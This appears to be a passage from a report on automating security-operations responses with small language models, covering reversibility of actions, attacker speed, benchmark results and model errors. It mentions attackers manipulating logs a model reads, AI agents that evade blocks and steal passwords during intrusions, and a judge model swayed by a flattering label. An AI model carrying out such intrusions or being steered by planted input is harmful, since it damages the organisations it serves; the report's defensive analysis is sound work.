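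Huynh and colleagues also tested whether the language model was worth including, by running ten invented alerts three times each. With rules and reference entries alone, the output met all the automatic validity criteria in 30 of 30 runs. With the model added, it met them in only 18, even though the validator corrected something in every run. The model also added 37.6 seconds on average. In another test, eight alerts queued for a model that could handle only one at a time, and the longest wait was nearly two minutes. These delays need not hold up urgent containment, because for high-risk alerts the advice comes afterwards.

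The comparison favoured the rules because all ten alerts fell into categories the rules already covered. The scoring also measured whether the output met set criteria, not whether an analyst found the advice useful. A model might help more with unfamiliar alerts, and Huynh and colleagues recommend using it selectively for them. Even so, their results give a SOC little reason to let a small model make decisions that rules already handle.

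In both systems, something other than the language model makes the decision. They support automating limited actions but provide little evidence that a small language model should choose the action.

### Sorting common actions

The table below applies the tests of reversibility and consequence to seven common actions. The last column gives a reasonable starting policy, which an organisation would need to adjust to its own systems.

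| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Nothing to undo | Usually very small | Model acts alone |
| Dismiss an alert | Yes, but only if someone notices the mistake | None, or a missed intrusion | Model acts alone only on well-understood, low-stakes alerts |
| Block an outside address | Yes, and the block can expire | Small, unless many people share the address | Model acts within limits, with a whitelist |
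| Isolate one laptop | Usually within minutes | One person stops working | Model acts alone on ordinary staff laptops |
| Lock an account | Yes, but the lost time is gone | Small for most staff, severe for some | Model acts alone on ordinary accounts only |
| Stop a payment server | Yes, but failed payments may be lost | High | A person approves |
| Delete data | Only from a working backup | Potentially permanent | A person approves, or the model has no permission |

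Several entries depend on preparation as much as on the action itself. Ghanem would let a machine isolate a production computer without a person's approval only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Likewise, a backup that nobody has restored is a poor reason to call a deletion reversible.

Even requiring approval may be too weak a limit for the most dangerous actions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that detecting and reversing errors can't be enough when the harm is irreversible and greater than the organisation is willing to accept. The designer should then withhold the permission or send the action through a separate process with its own authorisation. A model without permission to delete data can't delete it, even if it reasons badly or an attacker manipulates it.

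### When a dismissal is final

Dismissing an alert counts as reversible under a simple test, and some designs automate it. Mohsin and colleagues automatically dismiss false positives at Levels 2 and 3. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture* puts triage in the tier that needs no approval. Vallabhaneni and colleagues archive alerts below a confidence threshold for optional review, but escalate cases where the program is highly uncertain.

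If the model dismisses an alert about a real attack and the attack sets off no other alert, the dismissal may be final in practice. A policy based only on whether the software can restore the alert to the queue will wrongly classify the dismissal as reversible.

Ghanem's other criteria are more useful here. Attackers can influence the logs and messages that a model reads, and a SOC often has no independent way to confirm that an alert was harmless. Under Ghanem's rule, an action with both weaknesses belongs at Level 1, where the machine advises and a person decides. Yet Ghanem also lists alert triage among the tasks that already justify greater autonomy. These positions conflict if triage includes closing alerts, but not if it only means adding information to alerts and ranking them, because analysts can then still review every alert.

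A SOC can make dismissals easier to reverse by automatically reopening a closed alert when the same account or computer triggers another. It can also run a second detector that doesn't depend on the model. Vallabhaneni and colleagues use a statistical detector and investigate whenever either system raises an alert. These measures work best against attacks that leave several traces, as most did in Canale's simulations. They offer less protection against an intruder who logs in once and copies a file.

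The SOC can also limit which alerts the model may close. For instance, it might let the model close alerts from the mail-login rule that Tsegai and colleagues studied, where all 433 alerts were harmless, but not any alert involving an administrator's account. The limit still needs periodic checks, because an attacker who learns that the model always dismisses one kind of alert has a reason to make an attack look like that kind.

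### Harm while a reversible action is in force

Suppose a model stops an online shop's payment server at noon on its busiest day, and an analyst restarts it an hour later. The action was reversible, but some customers have bought elsewhere and won't return. A simple estimate of the harm is

*harm* = *h* × *t* + *f*

where *h* is the harm per hour while the action is in force, *t* is the number of hours until someone reverses it, and *f* is the part that remains afterwards. Easy reversal keeps *t* low only if someone notices the mistake, and it does nothing about *f*. A time limit caps *t*, but it also releases a real attacker when it expires.

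The values of *h* and *f* depend on who is using the system. Isolating an office worker's laptop may interrupt an afternoon's work, while isolating an ambulance dispatcher's could delay a patient's care. A safe policy therefore has to name the computers and accounts the model may act on, as well as the actions it may take, and it has to stay up to date as people change jobs.

Small actions can also add up to a large disruption. If a model mistakes planned maintenance for an attack on forty computers, isolating any one of them might be acceptable, but isolating all forty could shut down a department. Ghanem's limits on blocking addresses include a rate cap, and a SOC could apply a similar cap to isolations and account locks. Without one, an attacker who understood the system could deliberately trigger these responses and use the organisation's own defences to disrupt it.

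How much approval a SOC needs depends on the model's error rate as well as the action, because both affect the total harm. Slankamenac would tolerate mistakes in 1 or 2% of automatic actions. In the test by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, about 9% of the attack verdicts were wrong, and in the earlier invented example, 35 of the 50 account locks, or 70%, would have been mistakes. Each wrong lock might be easy to reverse, but at that rate employees would soon demand that the SOC turn the system off.

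Limits that suit one model may be too loose for the next, even if the permitted actions stay the same. Ghanem requires a person to decide whether to retrain or replace any model, even one that takes only reversible actions.

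## The case for automatic response without waiting for a person

Even with limits based on reversibility, some actions must wait for approval, and an intruder can keep working in the meantime. Some people in the security industry therefore object to mandatory approval. Google Cloud (2026) argues that attacks now move fast enough to make "traditional, human-speed triage obsolete". Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, advocates AI that detects and fixes threats at machine speed. On this view, a SOC should act at once whenever waiting would do more harm than acting, even if the action is disruptive.

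### The price of waiting

The earlier formula for when a review pays for itself counted any harm from delay as part of the review's cost. Setting that harm against the harm that approval prevents, waiting is worthwhile, on average, only if

(1 − *q*) × *c* × *H* > *q* × *D*

where *q* is the chance that the proposed action is right, *c* is again the share of errors the reviewer corrects, *H* is the harm from a wrong action, and *D* is the damage the attacker does during the wait. The reviewer's time, left out here, would count further against waiting.

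In the earlier invented example, 15 of 50 account locks were right, so *q* is 0.3. Suppose a wrong lock costs $200 in lost work and the reviewer stops 80% of them. Requiring approval then saves an average of $112 per proposed lock. If waiting for approval would let a real intruder do more than about $370 of damage on average, the SOC is better off making all 50 locks immediately, even though 35 of them are mistakes. Acting first can therefore be worthwhile even with a fairly poor model, when a wrong lock costs little and the attacker is quick.

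By the same calculation, waiting is better when a wrong action is expensive. If a wrong action stops a payment system and costs $200,000, the delay would have to cost more than about $370,000 to justify acting without approval. The choice therefore depends heavily on how far an intruder gets before someone answers.

### How fast intruders spread

The most quoted measure is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their movement onto another system. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives it for criminal intrusions in 2025. The security company ReliaQuest's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026) gives a similar figure, based on its customers' incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026).

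Other companies time different steps of an attack. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) measures how long intruders took to target Active Directory, the service that controls accounts and permissions on most Windows networks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) uses investigations by Google's Mandiant unit to report how quickly criminals who broke in handed their access to a second group. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that steals data from online services without needing to reach a second computer.

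| Source | What the clock measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, global report | First access to movement onto another system | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds |
| ReliaQuest | First access to movement within the network | Average 34 minutes, fastest 4 minutes |
| Sophos | First access to an attempt on Active Directory | Median 3.4 hours |
| Kutscher | First access to hand-off to a second group | Median 22 seconds |
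| CrowdStrike, hunting report | Account takeover to data theft, by one group | Under 5 minutes |

These figures come from intrusions that the companies detected or investigated, so none is based on a random sample of attacks. A few slow intrusions can raise an average a lot, so the median breakout time was probably shorter than CrowdStrike's 29-minute average. The Sophos median is much longer, but it is for a different step, and 84% of the Sophos cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

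Google Cloud bases its argument on the 22-second hand-off between attacker groups, which is the weakest evidence in the table. The hand-off has become almost instant because the first group now often installs the second group's malware while breaking in. This is a reason for a SOC to take minor malware alerts seriously, as Kutscher recommends, but it doesn't mean that the damage is done in 22 seconds. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 involved such a hand-off.

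Attacks that AI agents carried out in 2026 provide better support for automatic response. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation's network that switched tactics 29 seconds after a firewall or access control blocked it. Within another 17 minutes, it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person at a keyboard.

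CrowdStrike's rule was to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it within sixty. Meyers now calls that rule "kind of dead". The company is also moving away from breakout time as a metric because its president, Michael Sentonas, sees no gap left to measure.

Most intrusions are slower than that. Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* reports that attackers have been slow to adopt AI agents. In Mandiant's cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and 122 days in espionage cases. If a spy has been reading email for four months, the ten minutes a SOC spends confirming the finding will rarely matter much. But a SOC can't always tell at the start whether an intruder is fast or slow, which favours acting quickly when the action would cause little disruption.

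Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, outside the victim's business hours. An organisation with nobody on duty at night has a much stronger reason to automate than one with a staffed night shift.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, published its response times after AI agents attacked it in September 2026. Columbus reports that it detected the attack in 19 minutes, then took 19 hours to mount a first response and nine more to contain the intrusion. Its volunteers had to gather in person, so a commercial SOC would usually respond faster. Software that isolated the affected server on detection might have saved most of a day, but one person on call with the authority to isolate it might have done the same. The case is therefore better evidence against slow organisation than against requiring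 human approval.

ReliaQuest makes a more direct claim for automation, reporting that organisations using AI and automation can contain threats within 4 minutes, compared with "up to 16 hours" by hand. But this compares what automation can achieve with the slow end of manual work. It also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from waiting for a person's approval, because automation could gather the evidence and prepare the response while a person still made the final decision.

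### Alerts that nobody opens

Without a model's verdict, an alert often gets no review at all, as the Dropzone survey suggested. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need almost 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes.

Estimates of the share of alerts that go uninvestigated vary widely. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), respondents left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, with a median of 22%. The SANS paper puts the share at nearly half, citing the institute's own 2025 survey. Dropzone's figure was 55%. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey in which organisations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and left 63% uninvestigated.

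Sellers are involved in all four. Dropzone, Prophet and Crogl sell AI that investigates alerts, and Crogl sponsored the survey that TechSpective reports. TandemTrace sponsored the SANS paper, but may not have sponsored the survey behind the paper's figure. Respondents may also have meant different things by "investigated", since one team might count a glance at the alert and another only a search of the logs. The surveys all report a large backlog, but they can't establish its size.

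Prophet's respondents reported that even the alerts analysts investigate wait an average of 55 minutes before anyone picks them up, with a median of 23, and that the investigation then takes about 75 minutes. On average, more than two hours pass before a person could approve a response, which is over four times CrowdStrike's average breakout time.

In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later turned into a serious incident. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports 250 respondents. The 60% is the share of respondents who recalled such a case, so it doesn't measure the risk per alert, which may be tiny. A team that received 4,330 alerts a day and ignored 28% of them would skip about 440,000 a year, and it would be among the 60% if just one of those led to a serious incident.

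The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) attempts a per-alert estimate from 25 million alerts supplied by Intezer, another seller of automated investigation. It estimates that the average organisation receives 450,000 alerts a year and leaves about 54 real threats uninvestigated, or one a week. The article presents 54 as 1% of 450,000, but 1% would be 4,500. If 54 is correct, the rate is about one alert in 8,300, close to the one in ten thousand that Ndichu and colleagues cite for a large SOC. The published explanation does not support either number, so the figure of one threat a week is best treated as a vendor's rough estimate.

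The backlog is a good reason to let a model open every alert, but a much weaker reason to let it lock accounts or shut down servers. In the earlier example, a model that read all 1,000 alerts proposed only 50 actions, which a person could check in about four hours. Automatic investigation therefore clears most of the backlog even if every containment action waits for approval.

The argument is stronger for dismissals, but only if the model handles alerts the team was ignoring. A manager who sees the queue shrink may cut analysts, and the model will then dismiss alerts that a person used to read.

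### People make mistakes too

An imperfect model can still do better than tired analysts working through a queue. The best figures for this argument come from *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a test Amazon Web Services researchers built for AI agents that investigate security incidents.

They started with 129 patterns from real incidents and replayed them in cloud accounts set up for the purpose, so that the attacks left genuine logs. They added variations to reach 794 cases, with 475 attacks and 319 instances of harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as routine administration. Security engineers labelled each case. The agent then searched the logs and decided whether an attack had taken place.

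The agent correctly identified 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14. It correctly rejected 73.4% of the false alarms and mistook the other 85 for attacks. The paper's breakdown by type of attack implies a lower rejection rate of about 69%, or roughly 100 mistakes. The agent did worst on suspicious files, where it mistook more than half of the harmless cases for attacks. Begimher and colleagues attribute this weakness to the cloud logs, which don't record what happens inside a computer.

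For comparison, second-tier analysts reportedly detect 85 to 90% of attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. These are general ranges from SOC operations, where people typically work under time pressure with incomplete information. The comparison makes it plausible that an agent could match analysts at triage, but it can't show that the agent beats them, because no analysts worked through the 794 cases.

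The test also had a far higher share of attacks than a SOC sees. Six in ten cases were real attacks, compared with 20 in 1,000 in the earlier example. At the same rates, the agent would catch about 19 of the 20 attacks in those 1,000 alerts and raise about 261 false alarms, so 93% of its attack verdicts would be wrong. Analysts with the typical rates would do no better, raising between 196 and 294 false alarms. But an automatic system's false alarm locks someone out instead of leading to more investigation, as an analyst's usually does.

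If a wrong lock still costs $200, locking first is now the better choice only when the delay would cost more than about $2,100. An intruder with a senior employee's account could easily do that much damage, but employees would not put up with 261 wrong locks per 1,000 alerts. The agent's record is good enough to let it choose which alerts people should see first, but it doesn't justify containment after every attack verdict.

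Begimher and colleagues describe the underlying model only as a "frontier" language model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, so their results may not hold for a model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. A triage test of a 9-billion-parameter model, covered in the next section, is more relevant. Fast attacks and unopened alerts are problems for a SOC whatever model it runs, but they aren't evidence that a small model would choose the right response.

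### Software that locks accounts by itself

The case for automatic response is strongest for stolen accounts. The group in CrowdStrike's hunting report phones employees, tricks them into giving access to their work accounts, and can be copying data less than five minutes after taking one over. An approval that takes ten minutes comes too late to prevent this. Briefly locking out the wrong person usually does only modest harm.

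Companies already sell automatic response. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent, released in July 2026, that contains account threats in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace without waiting for a person. The article says the agent acts only on "high-confidence" threats.

How well that condition works depends on how accurate the system's confidence is. If the system is right 99 times in 100 when it reports 99% confidence, a high threshold will keep mistaken account locks rare. Language models' stated confidence is often less reliable than that. In the mail-server alert described earlier, the first GPT-4.1 agent reported 0.95 confidence that harmless logins were an attack, so a system that acted at 0.9 would have locked the account.

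A safer condition requires separate pieces of evidence to agree. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender XDR, combines signals from sources such as email, accounts and computers before it treats an incident as certain enough to act on. It can then disable the account involved. Administrators can exempt particular accounts in advance, and analysts can reverse the action afterwards. A SOC could apply the same conditions to a small model, for instance by locking an account only when the model's verdict coincides with a login from a new device and a sudden mass download. The model's error rate would then matter less, because its verdict alone could not trigger the lock.

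### When the security software is the cause

The speed of automatic response also makes mistakes more damaging. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out a routine update with a faulty detection rule that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the antivirus software removed or quarantined the file, as it was designed to do with any virus. Many of those computers lost their network connection and restarted repeatedly.

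McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but by then it had reached companies, universities and hospitals around the world. Quarantining a file is a standard example of a reversible action, but undoing it was slow. Computers with no network connection couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to go from machine to machine.

If a person had needed to approve each quarantine, someone would probably have become suspicious when healthy computers all reported the same infection in a core Windows file. Analysts make mistakes too, but rarely the same one on thousands of computers in an hour, as software does when every copy applies the same faulty rule. A SOC that uses one small model for all its alerts runs a similar risk whenever the model repeatedly misclassifies a harmless event, such as a new version of a common program.

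McAfee's software used a fixed detection rule and no language model, so the incident can't show how often a small model would fail like this. Supporters of automatic response can also fairly reply that organisations did not start having people approve every quarantine afterwards, and that antivirus software still removes files without human approval. Most organisations would accept an occasional bad update to stop known malware immediately.

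But a vendor can test a detection rule against a large collection of healthy files before releasing it, and a test that included the right version of svchost.exe would have caught this error. Testing a language model is harder, because its verdict depends on the mix of logs, names and messages in each alert, and no collection of past alerts contains every mix it will be given. A SOC can still run the model for some weeks without letting it act, and compare the actions it would have taken with what analysts later concluded. That would give the team its own estimate of *q* before the model can act on any account.

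## How often small models are wrong, and whether size is the reason

A SOC can measure its model's error rate during a trial period, but the team still has to find out why the model fails. Some errors are factual mistakes about security. Others happen because the model has no information about the organisation, or because it searches badly for evidence and closes the alert too soon. A larger model might fix one kind of error but not another.

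### Scores on security knowledge

Publishers of small security models usually compare them on CTI-Bench, a public set of tests about cyber threats. Most comparisons include two of its tasks. One consists of 2,500 multiple-choice questions about attack methods, security standards and threat intelligence. In the other, root-cause mapping, the model reads descriptions of known vulnerabilities and assigns each to a category in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software flaws. For example, a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database belongs under SQL injection.

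Three groups have published scores for overlapping sets of models:

| Model | Who ran the test | Root-cause mapping | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Cisco | 69.2% | 64.4% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Levi and colleagues | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Mulia | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| CyberSecQwen-4B | Mulia | 66.6% | 58.7% |
| CyberPal 2.0, 4B | Levi and colleagues | 81.2% | 69.7% |
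| CyberPal 2.0, 20B | Levi and colleagues | 87.4% | 75.7% |
| CyberPal 2.0, 20B | Mulia | 72.8% | 73.8% |

Mulia advertises CyberSecQwen as beating a Cisco model twice its size. On the multiple-choice task, that claim depends on Mulia's own measurement of 50.0% for Cisco's model. Cisco reports 64.4%, which would put CyberSecQwen almost six points behind. Levi and colleagues, who work on a competitor to Cisco's model and have no reason to inflate its score, measured 63.2%. On root-cause mapping, CyberSecQwen trails by one to three points whichever figure one uses.

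The 14-point gap probably comes from how the testers posed the questions and extracted the answers, since they were all testing the same model. Small changes in either can affect scores a lot. Mulia also tested an unspecialised 4-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family on which CyberSecQwen is built. It scored 66.7% when each question came with five solved examples, eight points higher than CyberSecQwen scored after its security training. CyberPal's 20-billion-parameter model shows a similar gap on the other task, scoring 87.4% in its makers' tests and 72.8% in Mulia's. Levi and colleagues had every model reason step by step before answering, which may suit a model they had trained to do so.

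A SOC therefore can't rank these models by comparing scores from different publishers. A high score also may not reflect knowledge the model could use elsewhere, because a public test can leak into training data. Mulia found a 72.3% overlap between CTI-Bench and an earlier training corpus, and removed the overlapping items before training the released model.

Even on the most favourable figures, these models put at least one vulnerability in eight into the wrong category. Such an error usually does modest harm, such as sending a repair ticket to the wrong team. Neither task involves an alert, a log search or a decision to dismiss anything.

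### Seven failed prompts

Mulia's check of 14 demonstration prompts shows more clearly what kinds of facts the model gets wrong. The seven that failed were a comparison of two well-known Java vulnerabilities, an explanation of a firewall flaw, two questions about the standard names for attack techniques, a review of a risky software build file, a list of warning signs for ransomware, and a question about which weakness category covers Python code that runs text as a program. The last failure is surprising because Mulia lists recognising weaknesses in code among the model's strengths.

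The firewall flaw, CVE-2024-3400, is in how the remote-access feature of Palo Alto Networks firewalls handles session identifiers. CyberSecQwen instead referred to a program at a file path that doesn't exist. According to Mulia, the model usually gets the broad category of a vulnerability right but often invents the mechanics. An analyst who searched a firewall for the invented path would find nothing and might conclude that nobody had attacked it.

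Mimikatz steals passwords, but the model called it a ransomware loader. Stale training data can't explain this error, because Mimikatz has been public for more than a decade. The model correctly identified it as an attack tool but got the type wrong. It made a similar mistake with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that numbers attack techniques. For an intruder who creates a scheduled task to survive a restart, it gave the number for creating a Windows service. Someone who followed that answer would inspect the computer's services and could miss the task.

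All of these answers are close enough to the truth to pass a quick reading. An analyst who didn't already know Mimikatz would have little reason to look it up.

### Do misclassified entries still reach a person?

In *OpenSOC-AI*, Garware and Zisad (2026) fine-tuned a general model with 1.1 billion parameters for under five minutes on 450 labelled log entries, then tested it on 50 more. It correctly identified the kind of attack in 34 of the 50 entries (68%) and the severity in 29 (58%). Because the test set was so small, the 95% confidence interval for identifying the kind of attack is wide, at roughly 54% to 79%.

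Before training, the same model scored 0% because it discussed the log entries in ordinary prose, and the scoring program looked for labelled fields. Much of the 68-point gain may therefore come from learning the required format.

Garware and Zisad write that the 32% of entries the model gets wrong "still surface for human review", but their paper describes no step that would make this happen. The model attaches a threat type, a severity and a risk score to every entry, and nothing in the system marks the ones it got wrong. The claim is true if a person reads every output, as the paper recommends, but then the correct entries need just as much reading as the misclassified ones. The model got the severity wrong for 21 of 50 entries. If a small business reads only the entries marked high, as a busy one probably would, it will miss any serious attack that the model rated too low.

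The test also couldn't show whether the model would dismiss a real attack as harmless, because the published list of categories has no harmless class and the model had to choose a type of attack for every entry. The published breakdown covers 43 entries from the six most common categories, and all 13 mistakes in it confuse one category of attack with another. That contradicts the paper's statement that the most common errors were wrong subtypes within the right category, since only three of the 16 errors remain that could be of that kind.

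Even the paper's worked example contains a mistake. The log shows a web request with a simple "always true" condition, a form of SQL injection. The model labelled it a union-based injection, which is a different technique, but Garware and Zisad count the answer as correct. The model's stated evidence also omits that the server refused the request, which an analyst would want to know first.

### What the logs leave out

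Planned maintenance, as in the earlier example, is only one kind of local context a model may lack. Tsegai and colleagues also list account roles, the purpose of each machine and change records. Three of the 225 attack alerts they studied were identical to a harmless log line except for the time and process number, so nobody could tell which was the attack by reading the line alone.

Levi and colleagues tested a related skill, adjusting a published vulnerability's general severity score, which runs from 0 to 10, for a specific product. The danger to a product depends on how its maker has built and configured it, so they gave the models these details and compared the answers with experts' scores. The CyberPal models were off by about 1.7 points on average and Cisco's by about 3.0. Formatting may account for part of the error, because an answer without a usable score counted as 10 points off.

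The CyberPal results were practically the same at 4, 8, 14 and 20 billion parameters. Among the general models that CyberPal was built on, the 14- and 20-billion versions did worse than the 4- and 8-billion ones. An even larger model would have no advantage if it wasn't given the product's configuration.

Tsegai and colleagues suggest connecting the model to records of roles and maintenance, but they didn't test this.

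### Looking for evidence in the wrong places

The October 2026 study by Tsegai and colleagues is the most useful for triage because the model has to find the evidence itself. Their test, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. The model receives one alert, chooses its own searches, and dismisses or escalates the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack.

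The five designs mentioned earlier all ran on an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1:

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | about 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate investigations and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
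| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | about 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 70.2% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from other counts in the paper. The simplest and cheapest design missed the fewest attacks. Having the model check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong verdicts but made 132 right ones wrong. Self-Refine corrected 16 and made 79 wrong, mostly without finding any new evidence before changing the verdict.

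Empty searches led to many of the missed attacks. When ReAct's searches returned no records, it dismissed 98.6% of the attacks it was investigating, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the model searched for the wrong name, machine or hour. None of the five designs checked for such search errors.

Across the five designs, 1,148 dismissals followed investigations that found no records, and 211 of the dismissed alerts (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole test, so dismissing an alert after finding nothing was no safer than dismissing one at random. In a SOC where nearly every alert is false, this practice would look harmless because few of the dismissed alerts would be attacks.

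Between them, the five designs caught 199 of the 225 attacks (88%), but the best single design caught only 60%. All five used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools, so a limit on what the model could recognise doesn't explain most of the attacks that any one design missed.

### How AIDA cut the misses

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, the group of agents that handled the mail-login alert described earlier. An agent called the Strategist decides what to look for, and ordinary software runs the searches and records the results, including searches that found nothing. The Strategist must then give a verdict and cite its evidence. A second agent, the Adversary, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third, the Judge, either decides or orders another round of searches. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs either a positive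 reason to think it harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it.

AIDA, which also ran on GPT-4.1, missed seven attacks (3.1%) on the same 1,247 alerts. It sent 18.4% of the alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. Most of the additional alerts were attacks the other designs had dismissed, and only about a dozen of AIDA's escalations were false alarms.

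The debate between agents accounts for less of the improvement than the design suggests. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss, so the drop in missed attacks came from the Strategist's own investigations. The Strategist's instructions are to treat dismissal as the riskier choice, to try different searches when the first ones find nothing, and not to take an absence of related events as proof of safety. A SOC could put similar instructions into a much simpler system. In a smaller test, the Strategist working alone caught as many attacks as the full AIDA design with less than a fifth of the computation, but it raised about five times as many false alarms.

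That smaller test, which included the small models, used 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks. Qwen3.5 9B with AIDA reached an F1 score of 0.952. It caught 50 of the 54 attacks and raised one false alarm, the same totals as GPT-4.1 on those alerts. Both models therefore missed 7.4% of the attacks, while the 3.1% figure is GPT-4.1's miss rate on the full set. Because 54 attacks is a small sample, Qwen's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. Even the low end of that range is above the 2% that Ndichu and colleagues give as the usual limit for alert filters in live use.

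Other models did much worse with the same design:

| Model | Attacks caught, of 54 | Share of escalations that were attacks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 10% | 0.098 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50 | 98% | 0.952 |
| Gemma4 31B | 54 | 64% | 0.777 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 58% | 0.656 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 87% | 0.717 |

Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance, escalating about 16% of all the alerts but only 9% of the attacks. When given more rounds, it corrected 18 verdicts but changed 33 correct ones to wrong ones. Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct on this same Llama model, and its security training may have fixed the problem. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test Cisco's model, and a good CTI-Bench score wouldn't be enough to show that the problem was fixed.

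Every score in this test calls for caution because two detection rules, both triggered by web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. The filter would be useless elsewhere, because such errors happen all day on real web servers for innocent reasons. AIDA's instructions could have a milder version of the same problem, because Tsegai and colleagues adjusted them using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

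AIDA was also tested on a second scenario with different attacks, where it caught 19 of 20 and raised two false alarms. For the attack it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert, and all three agents agreed to close that alert. The result is encouraging, but 20 attacks from the same family of recordings can't show how AIDA would do on another organisation's logs.

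### Large models choosing defences

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, an August 2026 study, gave leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI a planning problem. Each model saw a map of the steps an attacker could take towards a target, a list of security controls and a budget, and had to choose which controls to buy. The study measures the remaining risk as

*R* = the largest value of *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ over all routes to the target

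where each *p* is the attacker's chance of completing one step on the route. The attacker takes the best route left open, so protecting one route heavily does nothing if another is free. Suppose two undefended routes lead to a database. Two strong controls on the first route leave *R* at 1. Two weaker controls that each halve the attacker's chances, one on each route, bring *R* down to 0.5.

The models came close to the best possible answer on the four simpler maps but fell clearly short of it on the three more complex ones, which had up to 30 points and 44 routes. Part of that gap may be due to unequal information, because the program that calculated the best answer had exact numbers for each control, while the models were given only ratings such as high or low.

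The same models were also unreliable judges of one another's plans. Malacaria and Zhang included a deliberately poor plan, which scored 1.76 out of 6 when the judges didn't know where it came from. When the researchers relabelled it "optimal defender", its score rose to 3.44. In about a quarter of the comparisons, it beat the score that the truly optimal plan had received without a label. Because only the label changed, this result doesn't depend on the numbers behind the controls. A SOC that uses one model to check another's recommendation should remove any wording that praises the recommendation.

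The models did better when Malacaria and Zhang asked them to write a program that solves the problem. Every program found the best answer whenever it finished, but some ran out of time on the larger maps. For decisions this structured, a SOC can get more reliable results by having the model call a suitable program than by asking it for the answer directly.

### Right verdicts with weak reasons

*CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested 11 models on the engineering of encryption in small connected devices. The subject is far from alert triage, but the test scores the verdict and the reason separately, which triage tests rarely do. In one part, the model reads a technical claim, says whether it is true, and explains why. One claim is that wiping a key from memory straight after use is enough to protect it from a thief who cuts the power and reads the memory chips. This is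 false, partly because memory keeps its contents for a while after the power is cut, and the thief may cut it before the wipe.

The models gave the right verdict 88.5% of the time, while always answering "false" would have been right 62.7% of the time. The explanations behind the right verdicts earned only 53.4% of the available marks, and just 6% of them covered all four points the experts wanted. A model's accuracy did not indicate how well it could explain its verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 had the most accurate verdicts, at 97.0%, but its explanations were among the worst.

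For a SOC, this means a correct verdict on one alert is weak evidence that the next will be correct. A model that correctly closes one alert for a bad reason may later close an alert about a real attack for the same reason. Among the tested models with published sizes, the smallest has 32 billion parameters and the largest 1.6 trillion, so none of them counts as small in this report.

### What retrieval can repair

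Retrieval is the obvious remedy for wrong facts. If the software had fetched the official notice for CVE-2024-3400, the model would have had the real cause in its input. A SOC can look up ATT&CK numbers in a simple table instead of relying on any model to produce them.

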